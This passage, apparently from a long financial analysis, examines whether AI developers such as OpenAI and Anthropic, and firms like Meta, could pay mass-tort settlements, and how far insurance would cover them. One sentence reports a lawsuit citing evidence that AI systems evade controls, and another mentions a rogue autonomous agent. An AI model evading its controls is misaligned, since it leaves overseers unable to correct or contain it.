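Most of the product terms concern users under 18. They can use the apps for up to two hours a day, and not between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the limits. Meta must also hide like counts from them, remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, silence notifications at night and during school hours, and offer a feed that is not personalised by an algorithm. It must improve its age checks and give an independent auditor wide access to its records. If competitors agree to similar terms, the daily limit will drop to one hour and the night-time block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

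Like the escrow laws that protected the big cigarette makers, the conditions about competitors reduce the risk that customers will move to a company outside the deal. They also make Meta something of an ally of the states, as the law professor Eric Goldman said in The News International's *Meta's stock rose after an $18bn settlement* (2026). Shares in Alphabet, which owns YouTube, fell about 1.4% that day, and shares in Snap, whose users are mostly young, fell more than 8%.

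Meta's own shares rose by about 1%. Before the settlement, it had said in a court filing that penalties in the four-state case could reach $1.4 trillion, a figure that legal experts considered unlikely if not impossible, according to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). A defendant has reasons to quote a frightening total, so settling for about 1% of it shows little about how good the deal was for Meta. The $17 billion is better judged against Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion and profit of more than $60 billion. The settlement also left Meta's advertising business almost intact and ended a trial that could have led to a damaging appeals court ruling on Section 230.

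### What $17 billion over ten years is worth

A payment due in ten years costs a company less than the same payment due today, because the company can invest the money in the meantime. Suppose Meta pays $17 billion in ten equal instalments of $1.7 billion, one at the end of each year, and could earn 5% a year on money it keeps. The first instalment is worth $1.7 billion ÷ 1.05, or $1.62 billion, today. The last is worth $1.7 billion ÷ 1.05¹⁰, or $1.04 billion. All ten together are worth:

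$1.7 billion × (1 − 1.05⁻¹⁰) ÷ 0.05 ≈ $13.1 billion

Spreading the payments therefore reduces the cost by almost a quarter. It reduces the cash Meta needs in any one year even more, to $1.7 billion, which is less than 1% of its 2025 revenue.

Meta recorded a $9.89 billion charge for the settlement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). The same arithmetic may explain why the charge is much smaller than $17 billion. The guaranteed 70% comes to about $12 billion, which is worth $9.3 billion today if Meta pays it evenly over ten years. Without the charge, operating profit would have been $22.88 billion instead of $12.99 billion. Meta also spent $34.91 billion on property and equipment that quarter, much of it for AI. A year's instalment would be about a twentieth of that spending.

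The 5% rate is reasonable only for a company that is almost certain to pay. Claimants who feared a default might demand 15%, as investors in risky debt do, and at that rate the same ten instalments are worth $8.5 billion. A company at risk of default must therefore promise far more than a sound one to offer claimants the same value, and the larger promise further increases its risk of default.

### The claims that remain against Meta

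Meta paid to settle with most states, but young users, their families and about 1,300 school districts are still suing. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman in her negligence case against Instagram and YouTube. In May, Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap settled the first school district case due for a federal trial. The next such trial, over claims by the Tucson district in Arizona, is due in January 2027, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies.

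The four companies paid that first district $27 million. The Next Web's *Social media companies paid a school district more than its annual budget* (2026) multiplied this by 1,300 to get $35 billion. That is a poor forecast, because the companies were paying partly to avoid a verdict that every other district could have cited, and they need to buy that protection only when a trial is close. Districts also differ greatly in size and strength of evidence.

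States outside the settlement can also win large awards. In a case about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data, a jury found that Meta had deceived users, and on 21 October a judge ordered the company to pay New Mexico $25 billion. The claims differ from those over teenagers, but the award was more than 47 states together had accepted. It came to nearly $12,000 for each of New Mexico's roughly two million residents.

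Meta reported its quarterly results a few hours later, and its shares rose by as much as 7%, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). Revenue had beaten expectations, so the rise does not only reflect what investors thought of the judgment, but it suggests they did not expect Meta to pay the full $25 billion soon. Investors reacted similarly to *Engle*.

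### When paying over time fails

Companies in all three industries paid over many years, out of continuing sales, and mainly to claimants who would lose money if the company failed. Cigarette makers charged smokers more, opioid distributors drew on sales of other medicines, and Meta could pay out of its advertising profits.

This arrangement works better with governments as claimants than with injured people. Governments can wait for their money, and about 50 attorneys general can settle for the whole country. They can also pass laws that protect the paying company, as they did with laws on escrow accounts and appeal bonds. Someone with mesothelioma usually needs compensation within months and gains nothing if the defendant survives beyond that. Asbestos defendants faced hundreds of thousands of individual claimants, most of whom did not have cancer, and failed to bind future claimants through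 class settlements.

The arrangement can also break down when a court demands a large sum at once, as Philip Morris found in 2003. It fails when the company already owes too much to others or when its sales fall, and claimants can then quickly lose what they were promised, as happened with Mallinckrodt. Settlement terms can reduce sales if the harmful feature is the one customers pay for. Meta avoided this problem by keeping its targeted advertising.

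The states' suits would probably be the easiest for an AI developer to settle this way. The ten states now suing OpenAI could accept instalments, and a deal might require OpenAI's competitors to adopt the same safeguards. The families in San Francisco and Tumbler Ridge have less reason to wait. A developer that still spends more than it earns would also have to pay its instalments with new money from investors, who could refuse after a bad verdict.

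## How large a liability could AI developers pay?

OpenAI, which faces most of the AI injury suits, expects to spend $45 billion more in 2026 than it takes in. A settlement as large as Meta's would equal less than five months of that shortfall. OpenAI's ability to pay therefore depends more on whether investors keep covering the shortfall than on the size of the award. Anthropic is much closer to breaking even and has a large cash reserve. Meta, Google and Microsoft could pay all but an extreme award from the profits of their other businesses.

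### What OpenAI and Anthropic have

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). It expects revenue to triple from about $35 billion in 2026 to about $105 billion in 2027, but still expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027. The $45 billion it expects to burn in 2026 is roughly 80% above its own earlier forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). That implies a forecast of about $25 billion and an overrun of about $20 billion, which is larger than Meta's settlement with the states.

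OpenAI does not publish its accounts, so outsiders cannot tell how many months it could last without new money. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reported from audited documents that the company lost about $38.5 billion in 2025. That is more than the $34 billion it spent, so the loss must include accounting charges, and the cash figures are a better guide to what OpenAI can pay.

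OpenAI's largest future cost is computing power, or compute. An investor presentation from July put planned spending at $856 billion, up from the $600 billion OpenAI gave in February, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). Some of this may not yet be under contract. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts the commitments at $750 billion through 2030.

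Anthropic disclosed its finances in an S-1, the registration statement for selling shares to the public. It filed the S-1 on 26 October 2026 and amended it in November. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year and $17.0 billion in the third quarter alone, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but an operating loss of $567 million in the third, mainly because it rented $5 billion of compute at short notice.

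Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half, but it did not lose that amount in cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that the company's rising value had increased the accounting cost of notes that convert into its shares. On his reading of the filing, Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still held $131 billion, and took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half.

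The November share sale raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), though Dina puts the figure at more than $100 billion. Nearly all of the money should have gone to the company, because existing holders planned to sell only about 3% of the shares on offer, based on the share counts in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026). Even if the lower figure is right, Anthropic probably has about $200 billion.

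Anthropic has promised far more than that to its suppliers. The amendment of 2 November put its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute, Rijo reports. That figure replaces the $750 billion to $800 billion that readers had estimated from the October filing. Spread evenly over two decades, the commitments would cost about $45 billion a year, compared with Anthropic's annualized revenue of about $68 billion.

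In June, Anthropic had committed at least $475 billion to cloud providers, and it must pay much of this whether or not it uses the compute. Its customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future services. Most of them pay by usage and can leave with little or no notice (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). A lawsuit that frightened customers away would therefore cut Anthropic's income much faster than its costs.

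### What Meta, Google and Microsoft have

Meta earns much more than either developer but is spending nearly all of it on AI. Its free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) was minus $2.12 billion in the third quarter of 2026, down from $10.63 billion a year earlier, according to Xinhua. It plans capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion for the year. Meta could free more than $8 billion a year for claimants by building fewer data centres and cutting that budget by 6%.

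Google's parent, Alphabet, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, and Microsoft made about the same in the year to June 2025. Each ended its year with about $95 billion in cash and marketable securities. Claimants can reach this money only by proving that Google or Microsoft is itself liable.

### A stress test

The table below compares four liabilities with the revenue of OpenAI, as a standalone developer, and Meta, as a hyperscaler (a company that runs very large data centres). It rests on these assumptions:

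- Annual revenue is four times that of the third quarter of 2026, or $40 billion for OpenAI and $258 billion for Meta, and the litigation does not reduce it.
- The company pays everything itself, in equal yearly instalments without interest, and has no insurance or legal costs.
- It pays 10,000 individual claims of $1 million each over three years, as in the invented settlement with the man in Ohio.
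- It pays a Meta-sized settlement of $17 billion over ten years.
- It pays a tobacco-sized settlement over 25 years, using the original $206 billion for 46 states.
- It also has 25 years to pay for a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is generous, because a court would normally order payment at once.

| Liability | Total | Yearly payment | Yearly payment as share of revenue: OpenAI / Meta | Total in years of revenue: OpenAI / Meta |
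|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 claims | $10 billion | $3.3 billion | 8% / 1% | 0.25 / 0.04 |
| Meta-sized settlement | $17 billion | $1.7 billion | 4% / 0.7% | 0.4 / 0.07 |
| Tobacco-sized settlement | $206 billion | $8.2 billion | 21% / 3% | 5 / 0.8 |
| Catastrophe | $1 trillion | $40 billion | 100% / 15% | 25 / 4 |

The 10,000 claims and the Meta-sized settlement look affordable even for OpenAI. Paying $3.3 billion a year would raise its expected cash burn for 2027 by about 8%. But affordability depends heavily on the assumed number and value of claims. If only 500 families had strong cases and each received $5 million, the total would be $2.5 billion, or less than three weeks of OpenAI's current burn. If all 10,000 claimants received $5 million, the total would be $50 billion.

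A settlement as large as the tobacco companies' would seriously burden OpenAI, but Meta could manage it. Such a sum is conceivable, since states were seeking around $200 billion from Meta before they settled, according to Education Week's *Meta Reaches $17B Settlement With States Over Teen Social Media Addiction* (2026). American prices have roughly doubled since the 1998 tobacco settlement, so a settlement of the same real value would be about twice as large today. OpenAI would also find it harder than the cigarette makers did to pass the cost on to customers, who could switch to Anthropic or Google unless those companies had accepted similar payments.

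Neither company could pay $1 trillion promptly. Meta would need about 11 years of its current operating profit, before counting the charge for the state settlement. OpenAI is seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, but that figure is based on the price it hopes to get for a small stake while no such judgment exists. It could give claimants shares instead of cash, as Johns-Manville did, but the shares' value would depend on how well the company recovered. Injured people would bear most of a loss this large, whatever insurance the developer held.

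### Why a company can fail before it runs out of assets

In April 1987 the oil company Texaco filed for bankruptcy with about $35 billion of assets. A Texas jury had ordered it to pay a rival, Pennzoil, $10.5 billion for interfering with a takeover. Texaco could not get the appeal bond it needed for the whole judgment, and suppliers began to demand cash. It later settled for $3 billion and left bankruptcy in 1988. Although the case was not a mass tort, it shows that a company can go bankrupt over a sum it could eventually have paid.

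An AI developer could face the same problem in California. Suppose a San Francisco jury awards $4 billion against OpenAI, most of it as punitive damages. The state requires a bond of one and a half times the award, so OpenAI would need a $6 billion bond from a surety, a company that sells such guarantees. Sureties charge a yearly fee and usually want collateral. OpenAI has no rating from the major credit agencies, so a surety might demand cash or a bank guarantee for the full amount. That would tie up 30% of the $20 billion OpenAI is now trying to raise, perhaps for years. If the appeals court later cut the award to $400 million, OpenAI would get most of the money back, but possibly too late to prevent a cash shortage.

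The danger is smaller in states that cap appeal bonds, and federal judges, including the one handling the Tumbler Ridge cases, can accept less security. A California judgment also gives plaintiffs leverage, because a company that cannot afford the bond may settle a case it would probably have won on appeal.

New funding can stop without a court order. Dina reports that OpenAI has already cut back its current round and given investors more time to decide. At the rate OpenAI expects to burn cash in 2027, a six-month funding delay would leave a gap of about $20 billion, twice the cost of the 10,000 claims in the stress test. Investors could wait for the next verdict before paying, even if they do not expect OpenAI to lose its cases.

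Borrowing also makes developers more vulnerable to large court judgments. Lenders commonly reserve the right to demand early repayment if the borrower leaves a large judgment unpaid or its debts grow too large relative to its assets or earnings. A default on one loan often allows other lenders to demand early repayment too. A $300 million judgment could therefore make several billion dollars of debt due at once. OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to rely more on debt, so this risk will probably grow.

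A court could also restrict the product. Forty-two states have subpoenaed OpenAI as part of one inquiry, and The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* argues that an injunction limiting ChatGPT is a more consequential risk than any money OpenAI might have to pay. OpenAI's own forecast supports this. A court order that reduced its 2027 revenue by a fifth would cost it $21 billion that year, more than Meta will pay the states in total, while most of its computing costs would remain.

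On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX in San Francisco to halt the development of advanced AI. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the nonprofits' evidence that AI systems evade controls credible but calls their claims about existential threats speculative. A court is unlikely to order a general halt. A narrower order, such as a ban on companion-style conversations with minors, is more plausible and would cost a developer only part of its revenue.

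### What bankruptcy would do to injured people and suppliers

A bankruptcy filing stops injury suits against the company. Lenders with collateral are paid first, up to the collateral's value. The costs of running the company during the bankruptcy come next, along with some taxes and wages. Injured people are unsecured creditors, so they share what is left with bondholders, suppliers and anyone else without collateral. Shareholders receive something only if all of these creditors are paid in full or agree to accept less.

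Long compute contracts could greatly reduce what injured people recover from a bankrupt developer. A bankrupt company can cancel a contract, and the supplier then becomes an unsecured creditor for the damages. Suppose a developer is worth $60 billion in bankruptcy. Secured lenders take $20 billion, and costs and priority debts take $5 billion, which leaves $35 billion. If injured people have claims of $10 billion and bondholders $15 billion, both groups can be paid in full. But if the company also cancels its compute contracts and owes the suppliers $150 billion in damages, the same $35 billion must cover $175 billion of claims. Each unsecured creditor then gets 20 cents on the dollar, so a person with a $1 million claim receives $200,000.

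The suppliers' damages would depend on the market for compute, because a cloud provider must subtract from its claim what it can earn by renting the same capacity to someone else. If only one developer had failed because of its own lawsuits, a rival might take over the capacity at a similar price, and the damages would be small. They could be very large if demand for AI had collapsed across the industry. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud alone is about $121.3 billion, according to Rijo. Injured people would therefore recover least in an industry-wide slump, when suppliers' competing claims on a developer's assets would be largest.

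To keep operating, a developer would have to retain some of these contracts. It would then have to pay those suppliers everything it already owed them and meet the contracts in full, while the injured people waited for their share. Some suppliers may therefore recover much more of what they are owed than the injured people do, even though neither group holds collateral.

If an AI developer went bankrupt, states could usually continue suits to stop harmful conduct and ask a court to set penalties, but they could not collect the money outside the bankruptcy case. If the company was liquidated, penalties and punitive damages would rank behind compensation for actual losses, so some of the largest awards against the company would not reduce what injured people receive.

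### How Johnson & Johnson tried to cap its talc claims

Johnson & Johnson sought the benefits of bankruptcy while it could easily pay its debts. By October 2021 about 38,000 people were suing over its talcum powder, which they blamed for ovarian cancer and mesothelioma. The company had just paid about $2.5 billion, including interest, to 22 plaintiffs in one Missouri case.

The company then used a Texas law that allows a business to divide itself in two. One part kept the consumer products, and the other, LTL Management, took the talc liabilities and a right to draw up to about $61.5 billion from its parent and the consumer business. Two days later LTL filed for bankruptcy, which halted the talc suits. Lawyers call this manoeuvre the Texas two-step. A successful bankruptcy plan would have sent present and future claimants to a fund of fixed size, where no jury could award them more.

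In January 2023 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered the case dismissed. It held that a company must be in financial distress to file in good faith, and that LTL was not in distress because it could call on $61.5 billion. Johnson & Johnson then weakened its funding promise, and LTL filed again about two hours after the dismissal took effect, with an offer of $8.9 billion over 25 years. A bankruptcy judge dismissed that case in July 2023 because LTL was still not in immediate distress.

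Johnson & Johnson made a third bankruptcy attempt in 2024 through a new Texas subsidiary, Red River Talc. It offered about $8 billion and had collected claimants' votes before filing. In March 2025 the judge rejected the plan. He found that some lawyers had voted for clients without proper authority, and that the plan released Johnson & Johnson and others from claims without the claimants' consent, which the Supreme Court had forbidden in the Purdue case. Johnson & Johnson has since agreed to settle for up to $5.5 billion, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World.

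Google or Microsoft would probably meet the same objections if it moved chatbot claims into a subsidiary. If the parent promised generous support, that would show the subsidiary was not in distress. If it promised little, claimants could argue that the parent had put its assets out of their reach. But the Third Circuit covers only three states and the US Virgin Islands, and other courts have been more lenient. Courts in North Carolina have allowed a subsidiary holding Georgia-Pacific's asbestos claims to remain in bankruptcy since 2017, though Georgia-Pacific is solvent. Even an unsuccessful attempt can help the defendant by delaying trials, as LTL's filings did for most of two years in the talc litigation.

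OpenAI could meet the Third Circuit's test of financial distress more easily than Johnson & Johnson could, because it depends on investors to pay its bills. If a large judgment cut off that funding, a court would have little reason to doubt that the company was in distress.

### Could lawsuits bankrupt OpenAI?

In October 2026, the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World argued that any lawyer should now consider how an OpenAI bankruptcy would work. It counted 29 copyright suits against the company, besides the tort and state suits, and suggested that losing even one or two could be ruinous. It also cited analysts, including the writer Sebastian Mallaby, who had predicted a funding crisis without accounting for the lawsuits.

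Neither the comparison with Johnson & Johnson nor the injury suits filed so far support this argument much. Johnson & Johnson could have paid but chose bankruptcy as a tactic. Even if all 80 or so tort and state suits cost $50 million each, the total would be $4 billion, about a month of OpenAI's cash burn. At its target valuation, OpenAI could cover $10 billion by selling new shares worth 0.8% of the company.

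Copyright claims could cost AI developers more. Courts can award up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully copies, or $75 billion for half a million books. But Anthropic settled for about $3,000 per book, one-fiftieth of the maximum.

The evidence on funding is more worrying. OpenAI's current round amounts to 1.6% of its target valuation, and investors are already reluctant. According to Dina, two of them told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to go public at a lower price unless sentiment improves. In a July presentation, OpenAI projected that it would burn $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. A company with that plan could fail without losing a lawsuit, and a bad verdict when it needs to raise money could make it fail sooner.

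Ten states are suing OpenAI, and a penalty won by one of them may threaten the company more than all the injury claims combined. An award as large as the $25 billion New Mexico won against Meta would equal seven and a half months of OpenAI's revenue, and OpenAI would have to raise the money from investors while its appeal was pending.

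## How much of the loss could insurers carry?

Insurance would cover almost none of a $25 billion award. The best-known figure for OpenAI's cover against AI risks is $300 million, about what the company expects to burn in cash every two and a half days in 2026. Insurers have far more money than that but commit little of it to AI developers. Since January 2026, many have also prepared to exclude AI risks from other businesses' ordinary policies.

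### How a company assembles its cover

A large company rarely finds one insurer willing to risk hundreds of millions of dollars on it, so its broker stacks policies from many insurers in layers, which the trade calls a tower. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer agrees to pay the first $10 million of a loss itself. A primary insurer covers the next $25 million, and eleven excess insurers each add another $25 million, for $300 million of insurance in all. If the developer settles a case for $120 million, it pays $10 million, the primary insurer and the first three excess insurers pay $25 million each, the fourth excess insurer pays the last $10 million, and the other seven pay nothing.

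The limits normally apply to a whole policy year, so only $190 million would remain for other cases. In many professional liability policies, legal defense costs also count against the limits. Claims-made policies commonly treat claims with a shared cause as one claim, made on the day the first one arrived. If a court applied such a clause to 3,000 injuries from one model, all 3,000 people would share a single year's coverage. Asbestos claimants could often draw on decades of policies.

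Each insurer passes part of its risk to reinsurers, which insure insurance companies. An insurer with a $25 million layer might keep $5 million and pay a reinsurer to take the other $20 million. It may also buy protection against the combined losses from one event across all its customers. Reinsurance spreads a loss across more companies and countries. But many insurers use the same reinsurers, so losses from an event that hits all their customers at once can end up with a small group, as catastrophe losses did at Lloyd's.

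### One faulty model and 1,000 separate accidents

Suppose an insurer sells each of 1,000 businesses a policy that pays up to $1 million, and each business has a 1% chance of a full loss in any year. The insurer should expect an average of ten claims a year, costing $10 million. If the losses are independent, as with kitchen fires in different cities, it will get between 7 and 13 claims in roughly three years out of four. A year with more than 20 claims will occur less than once in 600 years, so $20 million is nearly always enough to cover a year's claims.

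Now suppose all 1,000 businesses use the same AI model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a fault in it causes a full loss at every one of them. The expected cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

The extra capital raises the price. If investors want 8% a year on the capital they put at risk, $20 million costs the first insurer $1.6 million a year, or $1,600 per policy, so it can charge about $11,600 before expenses. The second insurer needs $1 billion, which costs $80,000 per policy, so it must charge about $90,000 to cover the same 1% chance of a $1 million loss, more than most businesses would pay.

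Selling more policies helps only the first insurer. If it grows from 1,000 independent customers to 10,000, the typical swing in its yearly losses falls from 31% of the average to 10%. The same growth would only raise the second insurer's possible loss, to $10 billion.

Real cases lie somewhere between the two. For n policyholders who each have a chance p of losing an amount L, the typical swing (the standard deviation) in total losses is:

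L × √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

Here ρ is the correlation between any two policyholders' losses, from 0 when losses are independent to 1 when everyone is hit together. In the example, the swing is $3.1 million at ρ = 0 and $99.5 million at ρ = 1. Even at ρ = 0.05, it is $22 million, seven times the figure for independent losses.

According to Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, the main obstacle to insuring AI developers is that a mistake by one provider could cause many losses. He told the Financial Times that insurers cannot afford a mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, quotes him and compares the risk to terrorism, pandemics and nuclear accidents. It argues that hacking is easier to insure than AI because a breach at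 one company does not automatically spread to others with the same software. This overstates the difference, as CSIS itself cites the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a single faulty update to security software disrupted companies around the world.

Insurers can cover risks that cause many losses at once. A hurricane damages thousands of Florida houses on the same day, yet insurers cover many of them because they have a century of storm records and know where the houses are. A reinsurer can also use the same capital to back Florida storms and Japanese earthquakes, since the two seldom happen together. To do this with AI, an insurer would need to know which models its customers use and for what. A 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 market participants found that insurers collect little of this information, and most of the survey answers were based on opinion rather than data.

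In October 2025 the Geneva Association, a research body funded by the insurance industry, assessed generative AI against nine standard criteria for an insurable risk. According to CSIS, AI failed three of them and had difficulty with five more. Two of the failures are the size of the largest possible loss and insurers' lack of knowledge about how customers use AI. CSIS is inconsistent about the third, naming the average loss in one place and the frequency of losses in another. It gives four examples to show how widely losses vary, but they are so different in kind that an insurer would never price them together: the C$812 Air Canada paid in a refund dispute over its chatbot, the $25 million the engineering firm Arup lost to a deepfake fraud, a plaintiff's $110 million defamation demand against Google, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright class settlement. Insurers also have no jury awards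 to help them price injury claims, because no jury has yet put a value on one.

### What developers hold

In October 2025 the Financial Times article *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reported that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through Aon. A second person familiar with the policy told the paper that the figure was much lower. Everyone the paper spoke to agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible losses. According to Semafor, OpenAI had by then raised $60 billion from investors, so even $300 million was only half a per cent of that. The company may have bought more cover since, but it has not published its policy limits. In established lines such as property and marine cargo, a single large company can buy several billion dollars of cover.

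One bad verdict could use up most of $300 million in cover. In 2025 a Florida jury awarded more than $240 million over a fatal crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, as EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) notes. But most of that award was punitive, and insurers cannot pay punitive damages in California, where many of the ChatGPT cases are pending. California also bars cover for wilful wrongdoing, and civil penalties owed to a state are usually uninsurable. Even a policy with a higher limit would therefore largely exclude the awards most likely to endanger OpenAI.

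OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered paying claims out of investors' money, and both have looked at setting up a captive, which is an insurer owned by the company it insures. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their risks since the 2010s. The developer pays premiums to the captive, which builds reserves before they are needed, pays claims, and can buy reinsurance directly. If a developer puts $500 million into its captive and the captive buys $200 million of reinsurance, only the $200 million comes from outside the developer.

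Anthropic warned prospective shareholders about the same gap in its October 2026 registration statement. It said its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the harm an AI incident could cause, according to Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. It also said that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies list even remote risks in these documents, partly so that shareholders cannot later claim they weren't warned. The warning is therefore weak evidence that such an incident is likely, but it fits what Kalinich says about the market.

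Anthropic also disclosed uncapped indemnities and rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance in the filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal losses, so Anthropic could have to pay when its customers are sued. These promises probably apply mostly to copyright claims, because large developers' standard terms protect business customers against intellectual property claims but not against claims over deaths, injuries or defamation.

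Accounts of who paid for Anthropic's copyright settlement differ. CSIS says the company paid the $1.5 billion from its balance sheet. Semafor, citing the Financial Times, says only that some of the money would come from Anthropic's own funds, and EconoFact calls the split unclear. Sellers, writing after the registration statement appeared, says insurance did not fully pay for the settlement, which suggests that insurers paid something. Anthropic could easily cover the whole sum from its cash reserve, but insurance matters more to a developer that could not cover such a sum itself.

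### The new exclusions

Most American insurers build their general liability policies on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO introduced three optional clauses that exclude generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's description of them:

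| Form | What it removes if it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in separate policies for products and completed work |

An insurer that adopts CG 40 48 still covers a customer whose chatbot recommends a fatal dose, but one that adopts CG 40 47 or CG 35 08 does not. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), ISO defines generative AI as any machine-learning system or trained model that can create content or responses, including text, images, audio, video and code. American courts often read "arising out of" to require only a loose connection, so an exclusion that uses the phrase could apply even where a human employee made the final mistake.

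The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a still broader clause, which excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products that incorporate it. A defendant could therefore lose its cover merely because a plaintiff alleges that AI was involved. EconoFact points out that an insurer may be unable to prove that AI played a part in, say, a cyberattack, and this wording deals with that difficulty. In a suit over a chatbot's advice, nobody doubts that AI was involved, so even the narrower ISO wording would be easy to apply.

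CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that by April state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests from large insurers' subsidiaries. The insurers filing include Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG, and the filings cover general liability, professional liability, and directors' and officers' policies. Some insurers instead cover AI but cap that coverage at a small part of the policy's overall limit. In July 2026 ISO confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for autonomous agents.

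A filing only allows an insurer to use a clause, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that insurers will probably adopt the clauses they have filed. No public count exists of the policies that contain an exclusion.

Insurers' retreat is less complete than one widely quoted figure suggests. The Geneva Association compared 14 AI risks with eight kinds of business insurance and marked 90 of the 112 combinations, about 80%, as excluded. But a business needs only one policy to cover each risk, and nobody expects a cyber policy to cover employment discrimination. The same table marks cover for bodily injury from a defective AI system as available under both product liability and general liability. Defendants in a mass tort would rely on that cover, and CG 40 47 and CG 35 08 would remove it.

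### Policies that say nothing about AI

Most businesses bought their current liability policies before insurers began adding these clauses. Lawyers call this cover "silent AI" because the wording neither includes nor excludes AI. The term follows "silent cyber", for policies that turned out to cover hacking losses insurers had not priced.

Policyholders have the stronger argument that policies silent on AI should pay. A general liability policy covers bodily injury from an accident unless an exclusion applies, and American courts usually resolve ambiguous wording against the insurer that wrote it. A business can also argue that insurers would not have needed the new exclusions if the old policies never covered AI. Insurers can reply that the exclusions only clarified the existing coverage. They can also argue that a chatbot's output was not an accident, or that it falls under an older exclusion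 for professional services.

Coverage under some cyber policies depends on the actions of a "user". If that word means only an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover damage by a rogue autonomous agent. A review of the Hugging Face break-in, with contributions from around 700 corporate security chiefs, advised companies to check the definition.

The amount at stake is hard to estimate. A July 2026 report from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent cover. AIUC sells explicit AI insurance, so it benefits when businesses and insurers worry about silent cover. But in February 2026 the reinsurance broker Lockton Re also concluded that general liability insurers do not model or price AI risks.

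As with asbestos, the new exclusions do not apply to occurrence-based policies from earlier years. Insurers therefore remain exposed for the few years between ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and the date each adopts an exclusion.

### Specialist AI policies

A small group of insurers now sells the cover that others are removing. Munich Re has offered its aiSure policy since 2018. It agrees on an accuracy or error rate with the customer for a particular system, and pays if the system performs worse. Armilla AI, which sells policies backed by two Lloyd's syndicates, covers underperformance, false output and regulatory violations up to $25 million per customer. AIUC offers up to $50 million. In January 2026, Testudo Global started selling cover to medium-sized and large businesses that use generative AI and fear being sued over it. In June, the insurer CFC wrote AI explicitly into seven of its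 product lines.

Most of these policies are for businesses that use AI in a defined way, which an insurer can inspect. AXA XL's generative AI clause, by contrast, covers companies that develop or deploy their own models but not those that only use a service such as ChatGPT. According to EconoFact, the new policies are mostly narrow, and older policies may already have covered many of the same risks.

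Their limits are also small compared with the losses from a mass tort. A developer that wanted $1 billion of cover would need 20 insurers each offering AIUC's maximum, and it would need 200 to cover the 10,000 claims of $1 million each in the earlier stress test. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to grow from a niche product into a large market. AI insurance may grow faster because insurers can copy the method they used for cyber, but they will still need several years of settled claims to set prices.

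### Insurers' total capital

In 2025, US property and casualty insurers held about $1.13 trillion more in assets than they owed. The table compares that surplus and OpenAI's reported insurance cover with the losses in the earlier stress test and in a smaller case of 500 strong claims at $5 million each.

| Loss | Total | Share that $300 million would cover | Loss as share of insurers' capital |
|---|---|---|---|
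| 500 strong claims | $2.5 billion | 12% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 claims | $10 billion | 3% | 0.9% |
| Meta-sized settlement | $17 billion | 2% | 1.5% |
| Tobacco-sized settlement | $206 billion | 0.1% | 18% |
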